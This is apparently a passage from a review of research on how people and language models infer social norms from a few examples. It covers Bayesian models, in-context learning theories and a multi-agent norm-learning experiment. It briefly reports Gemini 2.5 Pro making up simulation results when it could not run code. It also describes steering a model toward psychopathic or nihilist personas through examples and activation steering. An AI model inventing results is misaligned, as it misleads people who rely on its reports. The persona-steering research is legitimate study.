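A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Say a learner expects the average weight that a group's members put on their group to be 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and thinks individual members differ from the average with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then finds out that four members have weights of 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.55. Her new estimate of the group's average is

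(0.3 / 0.2² + 4 × 0.55 / 0.1²) / (1 / 0.2² + 4 / 0.1²) ≈ 0.54

She now expects a fifth member, whom she has never seen act, to have a weight of about 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Before, she would have guessed 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.22. A learner who thought people's weights were unrelated would still guess 0.3. This is the same reasoning as in overhypotheses about rules, applied to a group's values.

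The same structure explains why people can learn abstract weights faster than particular ones. In a society of 20 people, there are 380 facts about how much one person cares about another. If the society has two groups and people use six principles, there are 12 group averages. One choice between two people gives evidence about at most a couple of the 380 facts, but every choice by any member gives some evidence about the group's averages. Cognitive scientists call this the blessing of abstraction. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) uses the same mechanism to explain how people learn their priors from earlier cases.

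### The simulated society

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their model in simulations, not on human data. They created 20 agents in two equal groups, gave each agent one relative, and had a learner observe 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions. In some decisions, an agent could accept a loss to give someone else a larger benefit. In others, it chose which of two agents would receive a benefit. The amounts varied at random, so the learner never saw the same decision twice. Most of the decisions it saw were made by its relatives and members of its own group, as might be true for a child.

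The learner's estimates became more accurate as it saw more decisions. It quickly worked out the weights of its relatives and its own group but remained very uncertain about the other group. It also identified the members of the cooperative community quickly, but its guesses about personal reciprocal relationships improved more slowly and contained more errors.

These results show that a learner can recover the weights if people choose the way the model assumes. The simulated agents were designed to use the same choice rule that the learner assumed, so the simulation can't show whether real children infer values this way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say their learner gets a rough idea of others' values from only a few observations, but even the smallest sample contained 500 decisions, an average of 25 per agent. That is far more than the three posts on the forum's removal page, though a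 child may well see 500 small acts of sharing and favoritism at home.

### Adopting the values of others

A learner can know what a group values without sharing those values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways that learners set their own weights. In one, called external alignment, the learner moves her weights toward those of the people she cares about. She may at first care only about a parent. If the parent gives a lot of weight to the group, she will come to care about its other members and then adopt some of their values as well.

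In internal alignment, a learner changes her weights to fit her feelings about particular people. For example, a father who puts little weight on gay people might discover that his son is gay. He can reconcile his principles with his love for his son by putting more weight on all people. May explains the change in American attitudes by much the same process.

Agents in the simulated societies at first mainly valued relatives and their own group. Impartial principles predominated after three generations when a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to a randomly chosen agent, and after around ten when agents mostly formed attachments to those they already interacted with. Without internal alignment, values hardly changed, because agents who only copied one another's weights could not arrive at values that nobody already held.

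### Tests on human judgments

A year later, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied the model to real people's judgments in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. A typical visitor judges 13 scenarios in which the car can either continue or swerve, and different people or animals die depending on the choice. For each visitor, the model assigns weights to features such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. It adds up the weighted features of those who would survive under each option, and the difference between the totals determines the probability that the visitor chooses to swerve.

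In one demonstration, Kim and colleagues inferred both individual and shared weights from 99 Danish visitors, who had made 1,287 judgments. For their main test, they drew samples of between 4 and 128 people from a set of 10,000 visitors. The model learned from each person's first eight judgments and then predicted the other five. Eight two-way choices say little about 18 features, the number in the matrix that the researchers give as an example, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about other people. They compared it with three simpler models:

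- One used a single set of weights on the individual characters for everybody.
- Another used a single set of weights on the more abstract features, also for everybody.
- The last gave each person separate weights on the features but learned nothing about one person from another.

The hierarchical model's predictions became more accurate as the sample grew. The model that treated people separately didn't improve, because it could not use the extra data. Kim and colleagues conclude that abstract features, individual weights and a shared average each made the predictions more accurate.

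This is good evidence that weighted features describe people's moral judgments and that a program can estimate the weights from little data. It doesn't show that people learn norms this way, because the visitors were expressing values they already had. It also provides little evidence about the norms of particular cultures. In the main test, the "group" was whichever visitors were in the sample, so an average for humanity as a whole could have produced the same improvement.

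In a further analysis, 1,727 American visitors took longer to decide when the model gave the two options similar probabilities. A weighted account predicts this, because closely balanced options should be harder to choose between. But someone unsure which of two strict rules applied might hesitate just as long.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) comes closer to testing how people learn about others' values. In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer characters choose between ways of dividing rewards and then predicted the characters' later choices. One character was selfish, another valued both players' rewards equally, a third wanted to come out ahead, and the last tried to lose. A single choice often revealed little about a character's motive. For example, both the selfish character and the one that valued both players equally would accept an option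 that gave them two more units and the other player four more. Their choices differed when helping the other player meant giving up some of their own reward.

In this experiment and another in which people predicted one another's choices, a Bayesian model with continuous weights outperformed more than 15,000 models that sorted others into distinct types at matching those predictions. People therefore seem to judge how much others care on a continuous scale. However, the alternative models used types of person rather than rules of conduct, and nobody told the players what was right when they divided rewards. Stanley and colleagues also found that most people gave their own payoff about nine times as much weight as a stranger's, so Maya, who gives herself no weight, would be very unusual.

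### When a shared value is a norm

In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, a group norm is an average of what members value. But a group can share a value without expecting anyone to act on it. Everyone in a cafeteria might return their trays because they like tidy tables, and not mind if a visitor left one behind. Someone who saw only the returned trays could mistake the habit for a norm.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) treats desires as personal and norms as constraints that everyone in a setting shares, so each person's behavior provides evidence about the same norm. Tan and Ong asked 200 American adults about two situations. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, while Casey looks on and can either ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. The other has the same structure, but someone drops paper in the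 street.

Some participants estimated how likely the norm was to exist and how people would behave with or without it. Tan and Ong put these estimates into several models and compared the models' predictions with what other participants concluded from Bailey's and Casey's actions. When Bailey left the tray, people thought a norm of returning trays was less likely. If Casey then objected, their estimate went back up. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgments of norms and desires.

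| What influences behavior in the model | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favor the first model, partly because participants said that norms change both what people want and what they do. For the trays, however, the model with desires alone did just as well, so the littering case supports their view better. Before they saw anyone act, many participants were also already sure that the norms existed, so they had little left to learn.

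Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, avoided this problem by using an unfamiliar norm. Their participants watched groups of five cartoon characters, some of which moved in straight lines, and judged whether the group had a norm of moving that way. Before seeing any movement, participants gave probabilities close to 0.5. Seeing just one character move in a straight line raised them. In the third experiment, which had 32 participants, the average probability was 0.32 when a quarter of the observed characters conformed, 0.57 when half did, 0.75 when three quarters did and 0.85 when all did.

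People can therefore learn a norm from conduct that nobody labels as right or wrong. By contrast, language-model agents in *NormGym* (2026) learned hardly anything from watching others comply. It is less clear that people learn such norms by Bayesian inference, because a model that merely counted how often characters conformed also predicted participants' ratings. Duan and colleagues found that the Bayesian model did better in a stricter test, but even there its effect was too uncertain to rule out zero. Their data also best fitted a model in which people infer norms independently of desires, whereas Tan and Ong's favored model links the two. However, moving in a straight line is very different from following a moral norm, and people may think more about desires when an act affects somebody else.

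### Learning a whole set of rules

Real communities have many norms at once, and *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes simulated agents that had to learn several by watching others. In a computer game, the agents gathered apples and kept a river clean so that the apples would grow back. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms, such as an obligation for cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30 percent polluted. A new agent considered 68 possible norms, each of which classified behavior only as compliant or not. It assumed that everyone else knew the same norms and was following them while pursuing their own interests. If others kept passing up apples they could easily have taken, for instance, the new agent judged a rule against taking those apples to be more probable.

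The new agent learned most of the norms within 300 steps of the game, while earlier methods that learned from punishment without a model of the game needed millions. It often missed an obligation for farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the agent tended to infer that they had no such duty.

The learner also came to believe in many norms that didn't exist. When the other agents followed five norms, it became confident of 83 percent of them, but these made up only 32 percent of all the norms it was confident of. When the others followed just one norm, that share fell to 6 percent. For example, the learner sometimes inferred a rule against moving while the river was more than 55 percent polluted. Agents never broke this rule, but only because the river never got that dirty. To save computation, the learner also updated its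 belief in each norm separately, so it could accept two rules where one would explain the agents' behavior. For instance, an agent that cleans the river at 30 percent pollution also complies with a rule to clean it at 40 percent.

This demonstration uses artificial agents, as does Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' society. It shows that a learner with discrete rules can infer too much from a little behavior, especially when it treats the absence of any action as possible evidence that the action is prohibited.

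### Weights and rules compared

The two accounts predict that a learner will draw different conclusions from a few cases. Suppose, as before, that someone can give 3 units of welfare to a fellow member or some other amount to an outsider. The table gives the probability of helping the outsider under each set of weights at β = 1, and under two strict rules.

| Outsider's possible gain | Maya's weights | Insular weights | Rule: "members first" | Rule: "help whoever gains most" |
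|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 (tie) |
| 10 units | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 units | 0.998 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 |

Even an insular person who weighs gains will usually help an outsider if enough is at stake. Maya prefers to help the outsider when the outsider would gain more than 2.5 times as much as the member, and the insular person does so at 10 times. Someone who follows the rule "members first" never does. A learner who thinks in weights should therefore expect a group's verdicts to depend on the size of the gains, while one who thinks in rules should expect the same verdict in every case of the same kind.

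They should also respond differently to a surprising case. If a member of the group helps an outsider get 10 units, a learner must reject the "members first" rule unless they allow for occasional violations. A learner considering the two sets of weights only raises the probability of Maya's from 0.5 to 0.70. Learning rules can therefore be very fast, but one misunderstood case can badly mislead the learner. Someone learning weights changes their view more gradually and never explains any single case with certainty.

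The basic weighted model has a serious gap, however. It ranks options only by how they affect people's welfare, so it can't represent an act-based rule, such as "don't drop litter". Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest filling the gap by subtracting a penalty from an option's value when the act itself breaks a rule:

value to the actor = welfare − δ × degree to which the act breaks the rule

The number δ represents how much the person cares about the rule. They leave it to others, including Nichols, to explain how people learn what the rule forbids. Oldenburg and Tan start with how rules are learned and reach a similar combination. Their agents learn yes-or-no rules but treat each violation as a penalty to weigh against rewards.

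This combination seems the most plausible account of what people learn. Someone can know exactly what counts as littering and still think it fine to drop a bag to catch a falling child. But if people learn weights too, a few cases are even harder to interpret, because a learner who hears only "not allowed" can't tell how large the penalty is. An experiment could test whether people learn a strict rule or weights by showing them three cases in which a group criticizes someone for helping an outsider instead of a member when both would gain the same amount. The experimenters would then ask about an outsider who would gain ten times as much. People who had learned a strict rule would expect criticism again, while people who had learned weights would be much less sure.

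## The view that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference

If someone pastes the forum's three removed posts into a prompt, a language model gets the same cases the newcomer saw. On one influential view, the model's verdict on the shoe advertisement comes from much the same kind of inference as the newcomer's, in which the examples shift probability among norms the model already represents. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning this way, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They wanted to know why a model trained only to predict the next word can pick up a task from examples, and they didn't study norms.

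### Hidden concepts in documents

Xie and colleagues start their explanation with the training text. Most documents keep to one subject and one format. A short encyclopedia biography, for instance, usually gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A program can predict the next word of such a page more easily if it can tell what kind of page it is. They call this hidden property the document's concept. A prompt that gives Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and then stops after Marie Curie's name doesn't look much like a biography, because it jumps from one person to the next. But it still contains evidence of the same concept, and GPT-3, an early large language model, gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word.

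In their theory, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

P(next words | prompt) = Σ P(next words | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The newcomer averaged over candidate rules in the same way. In the forum example, the concept is the norm behind the removals, and the next words are "allowed" or "not allowed". If the examples make one concept nearly certain, the prediction is what that concept implies.

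A network can match the formula without listing concepts or calculating their probabilities. Xie and colleagues assume the model has learned the statistics of its training text exactly, and any program that has done so must produce the probabilities in the formula, however it computes them. *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on generating tables of data, describes such a model as averaging over the hidden task instead of inferring it explicitly.

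The theory also needs several assumptions about the text and the prompt:

- Each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves among unseen states and produces a word at each step. The concept determines how it moves.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of the concepts behind the training documents.
- The marker that separates the examples, such as a line break, doesn't strongly favor one concept over another.
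- The examples favor the right concept over each rival by more than the prompt's odd format could favor the rival.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose each example favors the right concept over a rival by a factor of four, while the unnatural jump between examples could favor the rival by a factor of up to three. The right concept still gains by a factor of at least 4/3 per example, or about 18 after ten examples. If the jump could favor the rival by a factor of five, the proof would not guarantee that the right concept gains at all.

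Under these assumptions, Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit, so the proof doesn't directly cover learning a norm from three cases. They also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and were more accurate with more or longer examples. When the researchers removed the concepts from the training data, this ability got much worse. But larger networks learned better from examples even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones, which the theory doesn't explain.

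### Familiar norms and new ones

The theory implies that a model's prior over norms comes from the norms its training text describes, and that examples mostly select among them. Seeing three software advertisements removed might be enough for a model to select the rule "no software advertisements", because many forums have had similar rules. A ban on advertisements with an even number of words would be much harder to teach, and impossible if the prior gave it zero probability.

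This prediction depends on the kind of prior that training produces. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three artificial tasks. In one task, a network had to predict the next color in a sequence of colored balls drawn from an urn. The researchers varied the number of different urns used in training.

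Suppose a network has trained on only two urns, one with 90 percent red balls and the other with 10 percent. It is then given ten balls drawn from an unfamiliar urn, six red and four blue. A predictor that Wurgaft and colleagues call memorizing assigns probability only to the two familiar urns. This draw is 81 times as likely from the mostly red urn as from the other, so the predictor gives an 89 percent chance that the next ball is red. A generalizing predictor starts with equal probability on every possible mixture and gives a 58 percent chance.

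Networks that trained on many urns behaved like the generalizing predictor, and those that trained on few behaved like the memorizing one. With an intermediate number of urns, networks often generalized at first and shifted toward memorizing as training continued. Wider networks also memorized more. A model that behaved like the memorizing predictor would apply the nearest familiar norm to an unusual community, while one that behaved like the generalizing predictor could learn a norm that nobody had written down. Large language models train on very varied text, which favors generalizing, but they are also much bigger than these networks, which favors memorizing, and the urn experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

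### Outputs, computation and priors

Calling in-context learning Bayesian can mean that a model's outputs match those of a Bayesian learner, that its internal computation carries out Bayesian inference, or that it starts with the same priors as people. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the other two. In the urn example, the generalizing predictor's 58 percent is (6 + 1) / (10 + 2), so a program that computes this fraction gives the Bayesian answer without considering any hypotheses about urns. 89 percent is also a correct Bayesian answer, with a different prior, so a model that matches one Bayesian learner may not have the same priors as people.

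Most of the evidence concerns models' outputs. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used coin flips because the correct posterior is easy to calculate. When they asked open models to predict a flip in 50 different wordings, every model favored heads. Telling a model how biased the coin was helped little. Models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 percent regardless of the stated bias. Showing models example flips worked better. Three flips clearly improved their predictions, though even 100 did not remove the error completely.

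Gupta and colleagues then showed models 100 flips of a coin that switched from 75 percent heads to 25 percent halfway through. They compared the models' predictions with those of a Bayesian learner that keeps a running count of heads and tails, but multiplies both counts by a number γ before adding each new flip. With γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and lower values make old flips count for less. The best-fitting value ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models. The paper describes the discount as slight, but at 0.31 the latest flip eventually carries about 69 percent of the total weight. Such a learner would judge the forum mostly by the last post on the removal page. Gupta and colleagues claim only that language models' predictions behave as if they were Bayesian, not that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

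Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, came closer to moral content. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, whether a given statement was something it would say. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, each answered as a person with a particular trait or outlook would. The five main datasets covered three traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and two outlooks (moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning).

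The researchers also used activation steering, which adds numbers to a network's internal activity to push its answers toward a chosen trait. They propose that examples provide evidence while steering changes the prior:

log odds of the trait = b + a × m + c × N^k

Here b is the starting log odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, c and k are fitted to the model's behavior. With illustrative values of b = −4, c = 1 and k = 0.5 and no steering, the probability of an answer that matches the trait is 2 percent with no examples, 12 percent after four, 50 percent after 16 and 88 percent after 36. With steering that adds 2 to the log odds, the probability reaches 50 percent after four examples instead of 16. When the probability is near 50 percent, a small change in the number of examples or the strength of the steering can therefore change the model's answers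 substantially.

Bigelow and colleagues predicted the model's answers at held-out steering strengths, and their predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98. But like Gupta and colleagues, they had to depart from textbook Bayesian updating. With k below 1, each new example adds less than the one before, whereas a Bayesian learner who treated the examples as independent would weight them all equally. The adults in the island study also seemed to treat four violations as roughly one piece of evidence.

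It isn't clear how far the result applies to norms. The prompts presented the examples as the model's own earlier answers, so the model may only have been staying consistent with them. A model can answer like a moral nihilist without learning anything about what a community forbids. The equation also describes probabilities averaged over many prompts, and it covers only two options, having a trait or not having it, while a norm learner usually has to consider many possible rules.

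### The objection that any behavior fits some prior

Critics can object that almost any behavior looks Bayesian if researchers get to choose the prior. Suppose that after seeing three software advertisements removed, a model gives a probability of 0.5 that the shoe advertisement is forbidden, while the idealized newcomer gave 0.035. But a learner who used the size principle would also give 0.5 if it started out favoring the advertising rule 64 to 1.

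The same behavior can count as Bayesian or not depending on the assumptions. Wurgaft and colleagues note that earlier researchers called the generalizing predictor non-Bayesian, because a learner that knew exactly which tasks were in the training data would do better by memorizing. They call it Bayesian because they assume that networks also prefer simple solutions. They think the question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies another difficulty. A model produces its predictions directly, so training sets the balance between prior and likelihood, and nobody specifies either one separately.

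Defenders can reply that the view makes testable predictions once someone has fixed the prior. The learner who started at 64 to 1 must give a probability of 0.94 after one example and 0.015 after six, so a model that stayed at 0.5 throughout would not fit. The island study showed that people don't always pass such tests either.

Wurgaft and colleagues have the strongest answer for trained networks. They treated a network's behavior as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, with weights given by

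log odds of memorizing = c × N^k × ΔL − ΔK

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training data, and ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. After fitting only three numbers for each task, they predicted networks' outputs under conditions they had not used for the fit. For a task that involved fitting straight-line relationships, the average R² was 0.97. For a classification task, the predictions agreed with the network 92 percent of the time. A theory that could accommodate anything would not do this. But the researchers had created the training data themselves and therefore knew what the priors could be, which nobody knows for a commercial language model.

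The persona study provides a weaker test. Bigelow and colleagues inferred the prior from the same sort of answers they wanted to predict, and their equation is also an ordinary logistic regression, which can be written without reference to Bayes. Its success shows that the effects of examples and steering add up in a regular way, but not that the Bayesian explanation is right. The view has also failed at least one test that doesn't depend on a particular prior. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information.

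In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) removed the freedom to choose a prior by writing it into the prompt. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave a model the prior probability of each class and the information needed to work out how probable each result was. The model then had to state the posterior as results came in, and each correct answer followed from Bayes' rule alone.

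When five open models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, they ended up giving the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian learner that chose its own experiments. The newer models often picked the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability. Such failures are one reason some researchers train models to imitate a Bayesian learner. But when three of the models could reason before answering, their posteriors were nearly exact. In a harder version of the task that required simulations, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal learner when it could run code, but made up simulation results when it could not.

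These results show that current models can apply Bayes' rule, but do little to support Xie and colleagues' theory. The reasoning models wrote out the likelihoods and did the arithmetic, whereas the theory concerns inference that happens implicitly as a network predicts the next word. The prompt also supplied the prior and the probability of each result. A model that reasons about the forum has to come up with both itself, including a guess about how the moderators chose which removals to list.

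### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can look at a network's internal activity to find out whether it computes posteriors. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters generated by artificial processes with hidden states. Someone who knew how such a process worked could calculate the probability of each hidden state from the letters so far, and use those probabilities to predict the next letter.

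Balcells and colleagues could read these probabilities from the networks' activity using linear regression, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 processes. When they randomly reassigned the probabilities to different positions in the string, they could recover almost nothing with the regression. They then altered the activity to represent a different set of probabilities. The network's predictions moved toward the letters those probabilities implied, while inserting random probabilities had no such effect.

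This is better evidence about computation than matching outputs, because the researchers changed the internal state and the predictions changed accordingly. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes the models already predicted well, and they accept that the networks may represent some other feature from which the probabilities happen to be readable.

Learning a norm also involves a different inference from the one the experiment tested. Balcells and colleagues distinguish inferring which process produced the letters from inferring which state that process is in. Deciding between "no software advertisements" and "no advertisements" resembles the first, but the experiment looked for probabilities over states, and only after at least 15,000 letters, when the models' predictions had settled. To run the same test on three removed posts, researchers would first have to find where, if anywhere,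 a network represents the candidate rules.

### Whether models start where people do

A model could update perfectly and still disagree with people because it started with different priors. Gupta and colleagues concluded that most of the models' errors about coins came from poor priors rather than faulty updating. GPT-4's unusual answers in the number game might have a similar cause, though Ellis's comparison couldn't separate the effects of priors from those of updating.

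There is reason to expect such differences for norms. People learn many norms from a scolding or a raised eyebrow, while a language model learns mainly from text. People are more likely to write about a rule when someone has broken it or disputes it, so a model could have read a lot about contested rules and comparatively little about rules that everybody follows. None of these experiments tested whether language models share people's apparent expectation that a new rule will cover few acts but many people.

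Measuring a model's prior is also hard. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating passing one threshold and passing a higher one. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers contradicted one another in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and type of contradiction they tested. When they asked within a single conversation, the two stronger models rarely contradicted themselves. A researcher who asked about each forum rule in a fresh conversation might therefore collect probabilities that no single prior could produce.

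Even a moderate difference in priors can matter after several examples. A model trained on many complaints about spam might initially assign a probability of 0.95 to a blanket ban on advertising, while the newcomer assigned it 0.7. If the model updated in the same way as the newcomer, then after seeing three software advertisements removed, it would assign a 23 percent probability to the shoe advertisement being forbidden, compared with the newcomer's 3.5 percent.

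## The view that models complete patterns rather than infer norms

A language model might judge the shoe advertisement without considering any rules. Its training text contains many exchanges between moderators and sellers, and "not allowed" may be how such exchanges usually continue. The three removed posts would then help mainly by showing the model what kind of text it has to continue.

An early experiment gave this idea some support. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues put a few worked examples in models' prompts, then replaced the correct answers with random ones. On various classification and multiple-choice tasks, the models did almost as well as before. Showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the layout mattered more than giving correct answers. For example, if a prompt contains ten film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative"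 at random, a model that can already tell praise from complaint could still infer that the task is to sort reviews, and then sort the next one correctly.

This can't be true of every task. If a forum removed posts with an even number of words, the verdicts would be the only clue to the rule, and random verdicts would teach a model nothing. In later experiments, models used the content of examples when they had little other information. The models in Gupta and colleagues' study, for instance, predicted a biased coin's flips better after seeing a few of them. Min and colleagues' result also fits the Bayesian view fairly well, because the reviews themselves are good evidence of what the task is. But their result does mean that a model can give correct verdicts after reading labeled cases without having learned anything from the labels.

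### Conduct as pattern completion

Some researchers model people as completing patterns too. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) "treats humans like AIs and AIs like humans". It assumes that a person has something like a language model in the brain, and acts by predicting what someone like them would do in a situation like this one. The researchers don't claim that people really work this way, and ask readers to judge the theory by its usefulness.

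*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), by the same group, gives an example. Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. Her memory includes that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would make her even more likely to choose the banana, and she would recall it in many more situations. She needs no rule against eating a plate, because the network's weights already make that continuation very unlikely.

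Leibo and colleagues define a sanction as an act or remark that conveys approval or disapproval. Sanctions work as information, so an act becomes a less likely continuation for someone who hears that it drew criticism, even if nobody criticized them personally. A norm is behavior encouraged by a widely shared pattern of sanctions. People can state explicit norms as rules, which influence behavior much as text in a prompt does. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, enter the weights through repetition. The forum's newcomer and a model with three removed posts in its prompt would therefore be doing much the same thing.

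Leibo and colleagues' main argument is that their theory is simpler than its rivals. In rational-choice theories, people maximize something, and the researcher has to specify what. Leibo and colleagues claim to explain the same behavior with pattern completion alone. They treat even careful reasoning about consequences as a norm that particular communities teach and enforce, as when a firm expects its managers to justify decisions with a cost-benefit analysis. By the same argument, weighing hypotheses with Bayes' rule would be a practice that some people pick up rather than how everyone learns norms.

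The theory may not be simpler, though. It starts with a trained network, so it assumes the enormous amount of information about human conduct that the network contains. It also starts with an adult who already has a culture. Leibo and colleagues accept that it explains less about how people develop before that point, so it can't replace Nichols's account of how a child learns her first rules about litter.

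Completing a pattern is compatible with inferring a norm. In Xie and colleagues' theory, a network that predicts text well enough assigns the same probabilities to possible continuations as a learner who averages over hidden concepts. Researchers therefore have to determine which features of the examples a model's continuations depend on to know whether it has learned a norm.

### Norms as what a group enforces

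Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, thinks they should depend on enforcement. With Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, she wrote a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defines normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviors and adjust. An earlier definition, in *Normative Modules* (2024), also required an agent to be able and willing to sanction others.

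The definition rests on a model that Hadfield developed with Barry Weingast. In their model, a group needs a shared classification of acts as punishable or not, and members willing to punish accordingly. Punishment here includes mockery, criticism and exclusion. A court or legislature may supply the classification, but it can also exist only in what people visibly punish and what they leave alone. Members then comply to avoid punishment.

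Leibo and colleagues also define norms by sanctions, citing Hadfield and Weingast, but disagree with them about how individuals make decisions. Hadfield and Weingast's agents are rational maximizers, and Leibo and colleagues list that model among the rational-choice theories they want to replace.

Leibo and colleagues discuss an old worry that a cleaning robot would lack the knowledge to throw away a candy wrapper but keep a stray phone. They say that a robot run by a language model already has the knowledge that the phone probably belongs to someone, and that people can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Hadfield and her co-authors reply, in effect, that such knowledge comes from the past and from other places. They expect any attempt to build a fixed set of norms into an AI system to fail, because norms change and differ between groups.

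A visitor to a cafeteria where everyone returns their trays can behave correctly just by copying the others. But without signs of enforcement, the visitor can't tell whether it would be all right to leave a tray behind when in a hurry.

### A debate with a hidden entry rule

Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, tested whether language models can work out what a group enforces in *Reading the Room* (2026). In their experiment, three agents debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Two are members of a small community that know a norm and always follow it. They run on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The third is a newcomer that isn't told the norm and runs on Gemma-3 4B, an even smaller Google model.

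Each agent answers the question, and then they exchange answers and reasons over three rounds. If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the members share their work with it. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer answers more accurately when it can read the members' reasoning, so it has a reason to learn the norm. The agents repeat this process for 50 questions. At first the newcomer mostly watches the members talk to each other, and later it mostly takes part.

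Wynn and colleagues wrote 48 arbitrary norms. They adapted 38 from instructions in an existing test, such as including a check mark, opening with a greeting or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten use invented words. One requires members to begin with "gramblix", and another requires them to write "drendal" instead of "and". The researchers wanted norms that were unlikely to appear in the models' training data, so that a newcomer could follow them only by learning from the community. Real groups also enforce arbitrary rules about dress and greetings.

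In the simplest version, the newcomer's prompt contained a record of up to ten past debates. The newcomer still rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30 percent. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, largely failed to follow norms in this version.

This is a problem for Leibo and colleagues' conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's norms by observing sanctions. The record gave the model much of what Alice has, namely memories of what others did and how they responded. But in their theory, people also ask themselves what kind of situation they are in and what someone like them does in it, and the newcomer's prompt did not include these questions. Instead, it included an instruction to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others would not engage. A model that followed this instruction might have tried being friendlier or arguing more fully,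 but neither would have supplied a missing check mark.

### Four ways to add norm inference

Wynn and colleagues then added a component that edits the newcomer's draft before it sends the message. They call it a normative module, and tried four designs:

- Direct Edit shows a language model some past conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with the communication patterns in them.
- Infer + Edit first asks the model to summarize the community's criteria in a sentence or two, using only conversations in which members followed the norm. It then edits the draft to match the summary.
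- Theory of Mind keeps a running guess about the norm. It also estimates what each member believes the norm is and how strongly each one enforces it.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal, and looks for the simplest rule that separates them.

All this helped a good deal. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61 percent of the time on average, even though it never states a rule. The model inside the module also mattered. Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the three in the detailed results, averaged 69 percent, compared with 36 percent for Qwen3 8B and 35 percent for GPT-5 Nano. The difference was greatest for Infer + Edit, which reached 63 percent with Gemma 4 31B but 12 percent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 percent with Qwen3 8B. The smaller models were therefore much better at imitating the members than at describing the members' behavior and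 then following that description.

Some norms were much easier than others:

| What the norm requires | Example | Average rate of following |
|---|---|---|
| A symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
| An invented word in a fixed place | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| A word at least a certain number of times | "Correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Control over the whole message | Fewer than 50 words | 32% |
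| An invented word instead of a real one | "Drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| A word an exact number of times | "True" exactly twice | 17% |

The extremes were further apart, at 79 percent for the check mark and 6 percent for using "true" exactly twice. These figures are not very reliable, because a list of individual norms in the same paper gives 55 percent for the check mark. Using "true" exactly twice is still near the bottom of that list.

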